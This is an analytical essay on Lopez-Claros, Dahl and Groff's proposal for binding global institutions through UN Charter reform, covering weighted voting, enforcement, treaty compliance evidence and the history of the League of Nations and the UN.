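# The Case for Binding Global Institutions in Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff's Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century

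## What does the book argue, and what would it create?

In *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* (2020), Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Lyon Dahl and Maja Groff set out a plan to rebuild the United Nations (UN) so that it can make and enforce law. They propose this because global catastrophic risks are growing. These are dangers that could do severe harm across the world, such as nuclear war, extreme climate change or a pandemic. They argue that no government can control these risks alone, and that the whole world needs what well-governed countries already have: laws made in the common interest, an executive to carry them out and courts to enforce them. The book runs to more than 500 pages, partly because they also draft some of the articles that a revised UN Charter would need.

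Lopez-Claros is an economist who directed the Global Indicators Group at the World Bank and was chief economist of the World Economic Forum. He heads the Global Governance Forum, which works for UN reform. Groff is an international lawyer in The Hague with experience of multilateral treaties and international criminal tribunals. Dahl is a retired senior official of the UN Environment Programme and president of the International Environment Forum, a Bahá'í-inspired association concerned with sustainability. His earlier books include *The Eco Principle* (1996), on ecology and economics.

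The book grew out of a proposal by Lopez-Claros, Groff and Dahl that was one of three winners of the New Shape Prize in 2018. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body, offered the prize for new models of global governance. The short proposal, which has the same title as the book, already contains the main institutions, though the authors later changed how states would share out votes and how the UN would raise its money. Dahl and Lopez-Claros have since continued the project, and both helped to draft the Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024). The Forum released a new version in May 2026.

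### The United Nations as it stands

The UN operates under its Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded it and that all 193 member states have accepted. Every member has one vote in the General Assembly, so China, with close to 1.4 billion people, has the same voting power as Nauru, with about 13,000. The Assembly controls the UN's budget, but on most other matters it can only recommend. In the chapter *The General Assembly*, the authors count more than 18,000 resolutions by 2018 and judge that the vast majority had no tangible effect.

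The Security Council is smaller, with fifteen members, and much more powerful. Its decisions are binding, meaning every state has a legal duty to follow them whether or not it agreed, and the Council can back them with sanctions or armed force. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and any one of them can block a substantive decision alone, a power known as the veto. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) blamed American and Russian vetoes for the Council's failure to respond effectively to the wars in Gaza and Ukraine.

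The third body is the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which judges disputes between states. It can hear a case only if the states concerned have consented, whether for that dispute alone, through a treaty clause, or by a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance. *Strengthening the International Rule of Law* reports that 73 of the 193 UN members had made such a declaration, and that the United Kingdom was the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. Many declarations contain exceptions. Winning a case may not settle it either, because under the Charter a state with an unpaid judgment has to turn to the Security Council, where permanent members have a veto. After the Court held in 1986 that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations, the United States used its veto to avoid paying them. *Nicaragua Shall Not Be the Patrimony of Imperialists*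 discusses this episode.

### The argument, step by step

The authors argue for changing all this in the opening chapter, *The Challenges of the 21st Century*. Their reasoning runs as follows, though they do not number the steps.

1. Some dangers cross every border. Climate change, nuclear weapons and financial collapse are among the authors' main examples.
2. A state acting alone cannot control such dangers, however well it governs itself.
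3. Voluntary cooperation has not controlled them either. States join treaties only if they wish, can usually leave, and seldom face a penalty for a breach.
4. Within countries, people handle comparable problems through a legislature that makes law, an executive that carries it out and courts that judge disputes.
5. The world therefore needs the same functions at the global level, and the sensible way to build them is to reform the UN.

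Fossil fuels show how the first three steps work together. According to the book, keeping warming under 2°C means leaving about 80 percent of existing reserves in the ground. That would cost some countries a large part of their income and some companies most of their assets. Lopez-Claros and colleagues point out that no mechanism exists to make either accept the loss, or to decide how the winners and losers should share it. A government that limited extraction on its own would mostly shift sales to its competitors.

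If the first three steps are right, the world needs something stronger than voluntary cooperation, but they leave open what that should be. It might be a set of separate regimes, each with its own rules and penalties, like the one the World Trade Organization once ran for trade disputes. In the fourth step, the authors argue for a legislature, an executive and a court by comparing the world to a country. They observe that experts often point to failed institutions when discussing why the most troubled countries stay poor and violent, and they think the world as a whole also lacks working institutions.

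Their reasons for the fifth step are mostly practical. Nearly every state already belongs to the UN, and some useful parts of the Charter, such as the provision for states to place armed forces at the Security Council's disposal, have never been used. They think starting from anything else would be politically unrealistic, although they keep a successor organisation as a fallback in case the veto blocks reform.

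### One rule's path through the new system

To see how the proposed institutions would fit together, suppose the reformed UN wants a rule requiring every state to declare its stocks of enriched uranium and open them to inspectors.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues redraft Articles 9 to 11 of the UN Charter to let the General Assembly "enact legislation binding upon member nations", but only in fields that the Charter lists, including control of nuclear energy. They build on a plan that two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, published in the late 1950s and 1960s. Each state's number of representatives would match its share of the vote. National legislatures would choose the representatives for the first eight years. Voters would elect at least half for the next eight, and all of them after that, though the Assembly could delay each change by up to four years. Laws would normally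 need a majority of the representatives present. On sensitive matters the authors suggest larger majorities, which might have to include two-thirds of the representatives of the 19 most populous nations.

The uranium rule would bind every member once passed, including those whose representatives had voted against it. A state that thought the rule invalid could appeal to the ICJ, but it would have to obey in the meantime unless the Assembly or the Court excused it.

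An Executive Council of 24 members would carry out the rule. It would replace the Security Council and answer to the Assembly. The United States, China, India, Russia and the European Union would each have a seat, and regional groups of states would share the other 19. No member would have a veto. Lopez-Claros and colleagues would require a two-thirds majority for important matters, with votes weighted as in the Assembly.

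If a government hid part of its uranium, the ICJ could hear the case without that government's consent, because the court would have compulsory jurisdiction over all members. The Executive Council would support the judgment with supervision, sanctions or other measures. The draft articles would also allow the Assembly to make a serious breach of the disarmament rules a crime. UN civil police or national authorities could then arrest the officials responsible, and a head of state would have no immunity.

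The book proposes an International Peace Force to back up the courts and links its creation to worldwide arms reductions. The prize proposal calls it the International Security Force and is more specific about its size and purpose. There, Lopez-Claros and colleagues ask for 500,000 to 1,000,000 full-time volunteers and a larger reserve, and they would allow the force to make states comply with ICJ judgments as a last resort.

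A state could not escape disarmament by leaving the UN. Under the draft, the Executive Council would try to negotiate an agreement with any non-member, and if that state refused, the Assembly would decide how to have the disarmament plan carried out on its territory. The authors give this provision a single paragraph, though it is one of the scheme's sharpest breaks with existing law, under which a treaty generally binds only the states that join it.

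To pay for the system, each member would contribute the same fixed share of its national income, without the exemptions that complicate UN dues. The prize proposal favoured a share of indirect taxes such as value-added tax. By its figures, 0.1 percent of world output in 2016 was $75.5 billion, and a standing force of 800,000 might cost $70 billion a year. World military spending in 2016 was about $1.7 trillion.

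A rule on carbon emissions could not yet be adopted in the same way. The redrafted Article 10 mentions the planetary environment, but the lawmaking powers listed in Article 11 cover only peace and security, and the authors leave a similar article on the environment for later. This gap is surprising because climate change is one of the book's chief reasons for a global legislature.

### Weighing the votes

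A legislature that can bind China and Nauru alike needs a better answer than one vote each, and the authors think large states would never accept its laws without one. They adapt a formula from Joseph Schwartzberg, a scholar of UN reform. A state's voting share W is the average of three percentages:

W = (P + C + M) / 3

P is the state's share of world population. C is its share of world output, averaged across two measures, one at market exchange rates and one adjusted for price differences between countries. M is an equal membership share of 1/193, or about 0.518 percent. A state with 1 percent of the world's people and 2 percent of its output would have (1 + 2 + 0.518) / 3, or about 1.17 percent of the votes, compared with 0.518 percent now. The book's annex, *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly*, applies the formula to every member using 2017 data.

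| State | Population share (%) | Output share (%) | Vote now (%) | Proposed vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.515 | 16.947 | 0.518 | 11.993 |
| United States | 4.350 | 19.981 | 0.518 | 8.283 |
| India | 17.885 | 5.404 | 0.518 | 7.936 |
| France | 0.896 | 2.765 | 0.518 | 1.393 |
| Tuvalu | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.518 | 0.173 |

India's voting weight would rise fifteenfold and Tuvalu's would fall by two-thirds, but Tuvalu would still be heavily overrepresented for its size. If Tuvalu's weight equaled one seat, the Assembly would have about 580 seats, and China would hold only about 70.

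Under the formula, a state gains voting power if its population share and output share add up to more than twice the membership share, or about 1.04 percent. By the annex's figures, only 33 of the 193 members would gain. The other 160 would lose voting power, and since a Charter amendment needs two-thirds of the members, or 129 states, at least 96 of the losers would have to support it. The authors recognize this difficulty and describe the equal membership share partly as an inducement to small states, which would also get the rest of the package, including protection under a working system of law.

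The permanent members of the Security Council would lose more than the table shows. Any one of them can now block the Council, but their five shares come to about 24.8 percent of the weighted vote, so even together they could not block a decision that needed two-thirds.

The authors raise several objections to their own formula. It rewards governments for faster growth in population and output, which conflicts with the book's concern about environmental limits. Giving rich countries more votes because they are rich looks unjust. The equal share for every state repeats a fault of the US Senate, where a citizen of Wyoming has about 70 times the weight of a citizen of California. The authors defend the formula as a compromise for a transitional period.

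They do not dwell on how much their own position had changed. The prize proposal allotted seats by population alone, in bands, with 40 of 758 seats for each of the three largest countries. The same distribution reappears in the book as an updated version of Clark and Sohn's plan, but the authors set it aside. The change raises the United States' share from 5.3 to 8.3 percent and China's from 5.3 to 12, and cuts Nigeria's and Pakistan's from 2.6 percent each to about 1.25. This probably makes the scheme more acceptable to the great powers, but it also makes it harder to describe as a parliament of the world's people.

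### Are states enough like people?

The fourth step of the argument depends on what scholars of international relations call the domestic analogy, the inference that what keeps order among people within a state would also keep order among states. The authors use it openly in *Values and Principles for an Enhanced International System*, where they compare the independence of states under supranational institutions (bodies above states that can bind them within agreed fields) with the freedom of individuals under an effective national government. They write that every country has some sort of legal system and is used to settling disputes in court, so no government should find it hard to picture the same arrangement among states.

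Hidemi Suganami, in *The Domestic Analogy and World Order Proposals* (1989), traced this inference through proposals for world order since the early nineteenth century and called it presumptive reasoning. That seems right, because the success of courts within states gives some reason to expect success among states, but every relevant difference between the two cases weakens that reason.

The best-known list of differences between states and individuals comes from Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Bull was answering the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people without a government live in constant fear because even the weakest can kill the strongest. Bull argued that states are less vulnerable because a single blow seldom destroys one. They are also very unequal, so a great power has little to fear from a small one, and they can support farms and industry at home without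 any authority above them. For these reasons, he argued, states can form a society with diplomacy, international law and a balance of power, but no government over it. If Bull is right, the lack of a world legislature is not in itself a sign of failure.

Several chapters of the book contain material for a reply, some of it about nuclear weapons. The authors quote Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, who both concluded after 1945 that states could no longer expect to limit a war and needed a common authority. A country that missiles could destroy in an afternoon is much closer to being as vulnerable as Hobbes's sleeper, and Bull himself accepted that nuclear weapons had weakened his point. The reply is weaker on climate change, where the harm is slow and a small island state cannot frighten a large emitter.

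The book's best reply is stronger because it compares states with other political communities instead of with individuals. Lopez-Claros and colleagues draw on the anthropologist Douglas Fry, who studied "peace systems", sets of neighbouring groups that do not make war on each other. His examples include the tribes of the Upper Xingu basin in Brazil, the Iroquois Confederacy and the European Union, and the authors add federal states. Fry found six features in such systems: a shared identity, links between the groups, interdependence, values opposed to war, ceremonies that reinforce peace, and institutions above the groups for managing conflict.

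It still does not fully support the argument. The authors grant that the world now has interdependence, perhaps growing links, and little of the rest. It is also unclear from the list which feature is responsible. Common institutions may create trust between groups, or groups that already trust each other may set up common institutions. Moreover, the Iroquois council decided by consensus, which is closer to the procedure the authors want to abolish than to a weighted majority.

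They also point to evidence that states can live under law. They cite the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, who estimate that states seized territory equal to an average of eleven Crimeas a year in the century before 1928, when most states signed a pact renouncing war. Since then, a state's risk of conquest has fallen to once or twice in a thousand years. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, two years after the book appeared, makes that record look less secure. But even at face value, the figures are a problem for the fourth step, because conquest declined without a world legislature or compulsory court, much as Bull would have expected.

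Enforcement still differs, because nobody can arrest a country the way police arrest a person, and sanctions or war fall on many people who had no part in the offence. The draft Charter deals with this by making officials personally liable, which improves on the simple analogy, but how well it works depends on who makes the arrests. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, has no police of its own. The authors report eight convictions by the Court, four for contempt of court, and at least 15 suspects still at large.

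Police within a country are usually stronger than the people they arrest, but no Peace Force could coerce a nuclear power until it had disarmed. The nine nuclear powers had about 9,600 warheads in military service when the book went to press, and they have little reason to disarm until they trust the new system to protect them. The prize proposal tries to solve this problem by having all states disarm at the same time and in proportion, with two years of preparation and ten years of reductions under independent inspection. Governments would still have to start disarming before anyone had seen the system work.

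## Why do the authors think existing institutions fail?

In their first chapter, Lopez-Claros and colleagues give several reasons why existing institutions fail. Some international bodies have no legal authority over the problem they face, and others have authority but little money. Treaties are voluntary and easy to leave, and their monitoring and enforcement are weak. The authors trace these faults to ideas about states and their interests that date from 1945 or earlier. The faults cause inaction in different ways, and a binding world authority would fix some better than others, so whether the world needs a binding legislature, court and Peace Force depends on which faults are to blame.

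### Missing authority

The environment is the authors' clearest example of a field with no central authority. The UN's founders gave it no environmental duties, and governments have since addressed environmental problems treaty by treaty. *Responding to Global Environmental Crises*, the book's chapter on the subject, describes hundreds of agreements, usually with separate secretariats. UN Environment, the closest to a central body, is a programme with limited resources that administers only some of these agreements. No existing body can issue a rule when a new danger appears, so governments have to negotiate a treaty. They often do this by consensus, which lets the states with most to lose hold up the rest. The authors point to failed efforts at a convention on forests and to the lack of rules on plastic. Talks on a plastics treaty began in 2022, but the Geneva session of August 2025 ended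 without an agreed text.

Rhodes and Kemp, in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, found the same unevenness across other catastrophic risks. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, climate change and pandemics all have dedicated rules, although Rhodes and Kemp often doubt that the rules work. For asteroid impacts, solar geoengineering and catastrophic uses of artificial intelligence (AI), they found mostly gaps.

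The book has very little on AI. Its index lists two pages, both about a proposed Office of Technology Assessment. One of them mentions, in a single sentence, that some people fear AI could escape human control. The proposed office would study such risks and advise the General Assembly. The UN now has a body with a similar advisory role. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) recounts that member states launched a scientific panel on AI in September 2025, along with a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can make a binding rule, inspect a company or stop a project. The Dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), it led to a proposal to link existing initiatives, which could help countries develop shared safety baselines but not counter the dominance of the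 United States and China.

Informal clubs of governments sometimes step in where no institution has authority. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, have met since the 1970s, and the larger G20 dates from 1999. Neither club can make law. The authors complain that deputies settle the G7's communiqués before the leaders arrive, and that the members of both clubs chose themselves. In 2017 the G7 countries had about 10 percent of the world's population. The G20 includes Argentina but not Spain, whose economy was more than twice as large.

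That is a fair criticism of most summits, but in April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 agreed to triple the lending resources of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to $750 billion. It needed no new legal authority because every government present feared the same collapse.

### Too little money, or too little will

The UN cannot tax, so its work slows down when members pay late or not at all. At the end of 2025, members owed a record $1.57 billion to its regular budget, which was about $3.7 billion for the year. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the organisation could run out of cash by July. The UN's rules made the shortage worse by requiring it to credit unspent funds back to members even when it had never received the money. Under the Charter, a state that falls two full years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but a large contributor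 can seriously disrupt the UN's work before then.

Rwanda is harder to explain. The authors say close to a million people died in the 1994 genocide, and they blame the failure to stop it on the lack of institutions with the power and jurisdiction to act inside a country. But the Security Council had jurisdiction, because it could authorise force against a threat to peace. It already had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda, and no permanent member cast a veto. After Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers and Belgium pulled out its troops, the Council voted unanimously to cut the mission to about 270 people. In May it authorised 5,500 troops, but governments were slow to supply them.

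The UN's own inquiry, led by former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, concluded in 1999 that the mission in Rwanda lacked resources and governments lacked the political commitment to act. The standing force the authors propose would have ended the wait for volunteers, but governments would still have had to vote to send it.

The IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble, has far more money than the UN and can attach conditions to its loans. But the authors argue that a country's chance of a rescue depends partly on whether the Fund's largest shareholders see it as a useful ally. In *Global Horse Trading*, Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland (2009) found evidence for this. Countries were more likely to receive IMF programmes while they held a temporary seat on the Security Council, when their votes were most useful to the major shareholders.

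This is an awkward example for the authors because votes in the IMF depend mainly on economic size. The largest decisions need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has enough to block them alone. The authors' voting formula for the General Assembly would prevent any single state from doing this, but it would give the biggest economies more influence in the Assembly than they have now.

### Staying out and walking away

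The authors' main example of the weakness of voluntary treaties is the Kyoto Protocol, which limited developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Governments agreed to it in 1997, but it came into force only in 2005. The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified it. Canada ratified it but withdrew in 2012, when its emissions were far above its limit. The authors conclude that the protocol had no chance of reaching its goals, which they also consider too modest.

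However, the IPCC's *International cooperation*, a chapter by the UN's climate science panel, describes Kyoto's targets as legally binding and tied to well-defined mechanisms for monitoring and enforcement. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. Canada's environment minister estimated that complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The penalties gave Canada a reason to leave, and the treaty did not prevent it from doing so.

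Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period met their targets, though nine of them needed credits from elsewhere to do so. Some met their targets easily because their heavy industry had collapsed after the end of communism.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped binding targets. Each government now sets its own target and must report on progress, but faces no penalty for falling short. The authors add that the treaty's conference works by consensus, so a single country can block its decisions. The economist William Nordhaus argued in *How to Fix a Failing Global Effort* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) that voluntary arrangements encourage free-riding, in which a state benefits from other countries' emissions cuts without making its own.

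Falkner (2016), in *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics*, took a more favourable view of voluntary pledges. Governments had spent more than two decades negotiating binding limits while emissions kept rising. According to the War Prevention Initiative's summary, switching to voluntary pledges brought in reluctant states and made more ambitious goals possible.

Events since the book appeared give both sides some support. The authors wrote that even if governments kept all the pledges made by then, warming would be limited only to about 3°C. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments keep their current pledges, and 2.8°C under existing policies. But fossil fuel emissions, which the book reports were at record levels in 2018, have kept rising. The Global Carbon Project estimates that they reached another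 record in 2025, at about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The World Meteorological Organization found that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised, in a non-binding opinion, that states do not have complete freedom over their climate targets and that failing to take proper care can break international law.

Countries can still easily leave international institutions. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time, and its withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect. That month President Donald Trump also ordered it to leave 66 more international organisations and agreements, including the UN climate convention on which the Paris Agreement is based.

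Arms control treaties usually allow exit too. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites for another decade. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. No court had the power to settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after giving the required six months' notice. The authors treat this as proof that such agreements are precarious.

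New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The total number of nuclear warheads in the world's military stockpiles has changed little since the book's 2018 figure. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated about 9,600 for January 2025, but China's arsenal had roughly doubled, to about 600.

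Even one of the book's success stories, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, has weakened. Campaigners and middle-sized states achieved it without the great powers, and Russia never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave because their governments did not want to give up a weapon that Russia could use against them. All five had left by February 2026. This supports the authors on one point, since a ban that some states ignore can endanger those that obey it.

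### The veto in use

The Security Council has many of the powers that other bodies lack, and the authors blame the veto for its failure to use them. The recent record supports their view. Inter Press Service reported that permanent members cast eight vetoes in 2024, the most since 1986, and that the Council adopted only 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991. According to CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council*, American vetoes helped delay a ceasefire resolution on Gaza until 171 days into the war.

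Counting vetoes understates their effect, because governments often weaken or drop a draft that they expect a permanent member to block. The permanent members also use the power very differently, and France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since 1989. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto, which puts pressure on that state to explain itself but does not overturn the veto.

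Without the veto the Council could pass more resolutions, but states would not always comply with them. When the Gaza resolution finally passed, Israel's government immediately said that it would ignore the resolution. The authors themselves mention a resolution calling for a 30-day ceasefire in Syria, which even some states that voted for it disregarded.

### National interest

The authors' deepest explanation is the way governments think. A government answers to the people within its borders, and officials judge an international rule by what it does for those people. That made more sense when most harm stayed inside one country. With climate change, it leads to the free-riding that Nordhaus described. *Managing Global Catastrophic Risks in the 21st Century* (Falk and Lopez-Claros, 2024) returns to whether arrangements made in 1945 are still adequate.

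The same attitude affects monitoring. In a footnote, Lopez-Claros and colleagues report that governments insisted on using only data from their own statistical offices, or data those offices had checked, to measure progress toward the UN's development goals. UN agencies may not use satellite data without the government's approval, so a government that is doing badly can influence the evidence against it.

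### Is enforcement the missing part?

The broadest evidence on what treaties achieve comes from Steven Hoffman, Prativa Baral and colleagues' *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2022). They collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones in a meta-analysis. Treaties had mostly failed to achieve what governments wanted from them, except in trade and finance. In the other fields, including the environment, human rights and security, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that showed potential to improve results.

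Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff would largely expect this. However, Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing what governments regarded as normal behaviour, and less through longer-term legal processes. That is harder to reconcile with a plan that relies so much on courts.

It is also hard to separate cause from effect in this evidence, because governments accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply. For example, researchers had found that states which accepted an IMF rule against restricting certain foreign payments tended to keep to it. But when Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, accounted for the differences between states that accepted the rule and states that did not, little of the rule's apparent effect remained.

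Scholars have long disagreed about how much penalties matter to treaty compliance. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states keep most of their promises, and that breaches usually come from unclear rules or a lack of means. If so, practical help will do more good than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) replied that compliance looks good because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway, and that more demanding treaties need stronger enforcement. This view better supports the authors' case, since disarmament and an end to fossil fuels would require a great deal of states.

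But enforcement needs continued support from powerful states. The World Trade Organization, which the authors mention as a success, had one of the strongest enforcement systems in international law. Its judges could rule against any member, and a state that won could put tariffs on one that refused to comply. However, members had to agree on each new appeal judge. In December 2019, a month before the book came out, the appeal body became unable to hear cases because the United States had blocked appointments.

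The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the obvious counterexample to these failures. The authors mention it only briefly, as a treaty often considered a great success, though its design would have helped their argument. Members restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members, which makes staying out expensive, and a common fund helps developing countries pay for the change. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical, and the decision binds those who voted against it. This is close to the lawmaking the authors want, though only in one narrow field.

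Yet governments also had unusually good reasons to cooperate on ozone. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Cass Sunstein (2007) compared estimates of the two treaties' costs and benefits for the United States. Cutting ozone-damaging chemicals would cost it about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1.3 trillion, even if no other country took part. Kyoto would cost it about $325 billion and bring benefits of about $12 billion. Estimates of climate damage have risen a lot since then, but these figures help explain why the United States led on one treaty and rejected the other.

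The Montreal Protocol has also survived a serious breach without a court or a fine. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas the treaty bans, had been rising since about 2012. A second team traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. In this case, independent measurements and a government that wanted to avoid blame were enough to enforce the ban.

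Weak enforcement therefore looks like a cause of failure in some cases and a symptom in others. A government may want an agreement to work but hold back because it expects others to cheat, which was roughly the position of Russia's neighbours on landmines. Penalties can help by making everyone's promises more believable. Another government may think an agreement's burdens outweigh its benefits, as the United States did with Kyoto, and it will then refuse the penalties too. The authors would get around such refusals by binding every state to the majority's decisions. But governments would first have to accept that arrangement, and those that expect to be outvoted have the most reason to refuse.

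Nordhaus's own proposal needs less agreement. A "climate club" of willing countries would set a common minimum carbon price and put tariffs on imports from countries outside it, giving them a financial reason to join without a world authority ordering them to. The European Union took a step in this direction in January 2026, when it began applying a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and several other goods.

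## What do the authors learn from history, and how could the Charter change?

Governments have often rejected or weakened plans for binding world institutions. In *A History of Global Governance*, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff conclude that the founders of the League of Nations and the UN made both institutions too weak to keep the peace. They draw hope mainly from the European Union (EU), whose members have gradually given real power to common institutions.

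### From Dante to Kant

The idea of an authority above states is old. In about 1311 the poet Dante Alighieri argued that the world needed a single government, under an emperor, to settle disputes between rulers. William Penn, the founder of Pennsylvania, proposed a European parliament in 1693 that would leave each ruler in charge at home. Twenty years later the French cleric Charles de Saint-Pierre wanted a confederation in which no member could resist all the others combined. The authors see this as an early version of collective security, in which all members agree to act together against any state that breaks the peace. In the late eighteenth century the philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a voluntary federation of nations under agreed rules and hoped it would grow into "a perfect civil union of mankind".

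Kant supports the authors less than they suggest. The federation he proposes in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) protects its members' freedom but has no power to coerce them, so it looks more like the League of Nations than the authors' plan. The United States is a closer model, because in 1787 its founders replaced a loose confederation of 13 states with a federal government whose laws bound citizens directly.

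### The League of Nations

The League grew out of the First World War, and its chief champion was the American president Woodrow Wilson. Members promised to respect and defend each other's territory and independence. They also agreed to try arbitration or conciliation before fighting, with delays of up to nine months to let tempers cool, but they could still go to war if that failed.

The authors find two main faults in the League of Nations' design. Most decisions needed unanimity, which in effect gave every member a veto, and the League had little means of enforcement. It failed to stop Japan in Manchuria, Italy in Ethiopia or Germany in the Rhineland, and members that disliked its resolutions could leave.

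The United States never joined the League of Nations. Senator William Borah feared that collective security would lead to more wars and make America the world's policeman. Henry Cabot Lodge, the majority leader, would accept membership only with 14 reservations, one of which removed the duty to defend other members. Wilson refused to compromise and then had a severe stroke. In March 1920 the treaty fell seven votes short in the Senate.

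The authors blame the League's failure partly on its structure, but above all on the nationalism and militarism of its members, which it was too weak to overcome. They give less weight to the absence of the United States, though they take that explanation seriously. When the League's members considered sanctions against Italy in 1935, for instance, they knew American firms might take over the trade. But the United States joined the UN at the start and without reservations, and wars still continued.

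The comparison with the UN shows that American membership is not enough to keep the peace, but American absence may still have done considerable harm in the 1930s. Ethiopia is also a poor example of the damage done by requiring unanimity. Italy could not stop the other members from imposing sanctions, and about 50 of them did. But they left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships, partly because the British and French governments still hoped for Mussolini's help against Germany. Both governments would probably have made the same choice under majority rule.

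The League did have some successes. In 1925 Greece invaded Bulgaria and then withdrew at the League's request. The authors note in a footnote that such successes tended to involve states of roughly equal standing.

### How the UN lost its federal design

Within three weeks of the United States entering the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee to plan a new organisation. According to records the authors cite, its members concentrated until October 1943 on a federal design, with a legislature whose laws would bind member states. They also discussed a bill of rights, in case the legislature tried to extend its powers.

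Several things then worked against the plan. Sumner Welles, the senior official who most favoured it, left the State Department shortly before the Allies met in Moscow in October 1943. The Soviet government cared more about a second front against Germany, and the authors infer that it would accept collective security only if each great power could block action. American officials also remembered the Senate's vote of 1920. The Senate now voted 85 to 5 for a new organisation, but one based on the "sovereign equality" of states. The planners gave up the legislature and then the bill of rights. Some of them apparently worried that a right to petition the international court would draw attention to racial discrimination in the United States.

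The Charter gave every state one vote in a weak General Assembly and gave the great powers a veto in the Security Council. Many smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference of 1945. China's foreign minister, T.V. Soong, even offered to give up his country's veto if the other powers did the same. The powers kept their vetoes, but as a concession the Charter included Article 109, which allows for a conference to review it.

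Justin Haner (2026), in *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter*, describes the veto as the Soviet Union's condition for joining, but the American government wanted one too. Secretary of State Cordell Hull told senators in 1944 that the United States would not stay in the organisation for a day without it. At San Francisco, Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the Charter in front of the smaller states to show that defeating the veto would mean having no Charter.

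Without the veto, there might have been no UN, or one without the two strongest states. The authors acknowledge that creating the Charter required accepting its flaws. They say less about whether that compromise was worthwhile, and a reader who thinks it was will be more cautious about renegotiating it.

### Who was the League for?

The authors treat the League as a first, tentative attempt to pool sovereignty to prevent war. Maiolo and Robson (2025), in *The League of Nations*, argue that its leading powers, especially Britain and France, used it to control the world's resources, weapons and populations, and reject the view that it was a flawed experiment in cooperation. Under its "mandates", for example, the victors governed former German and Ottoman territories. The League's disarmament talks covered weapons but left out industrial capacity and raw materials, where the victors had a large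 advantage.

Maiolo and Robson also think the United States was more involved in the League than most accounts suggest. American foundations gave League bodies at least $5.5 million, and in 1934 the government joined the International Labour Organisation, one of the League's main agencies. They think the UN kept the same hierarchy behind a show of equality, with the permanent members at the top.

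They overstate how well the League worked. They call it a near-total security success by its own standards, yet Germany occupied France twenty years after the League began work. But they have good evidence about who held power in the League, and it raises a different worry about reform, that better enforcement could make such a body more dangerous if it mostly serves its strongest members. In the early 1930s French officials promoted a League air force, though they did not expect to get one. The aircraft and crews would have come from the industrialised countries, and some supporters were willing to let the force bomb civilians.

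The authors' International Peace Force would operate under a system without vetoes, which would be a safeguard. But votes would still depend partly on wealth.

### Grenville Clark's alternative

Grenville Clark, whose later plan the authors build on, criticised the Charter before governments had finished writing it. In a letter to *The New York Times* in October 1944, he argued that giving every state an equal vote would guarantee a powerless Assembly, because nobody would let Panama and Luxembourg count as much as the United States and the Soviet Union on questions of war. He also argued that the veto would let any one of five states paralyse the organisation.

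Clark wanted an Assembly with weighted votes and binding powers, but only over war and peace. The Security Council would act as its agent, and a court would make final judgments in disputes between states. Maiolo and Robson's worry applies here too, because weighting votes by population would have given the four largest powers control in 1944, partly because Britain's total included 557 million people across its Empire and Commonwealth, most of them in India.

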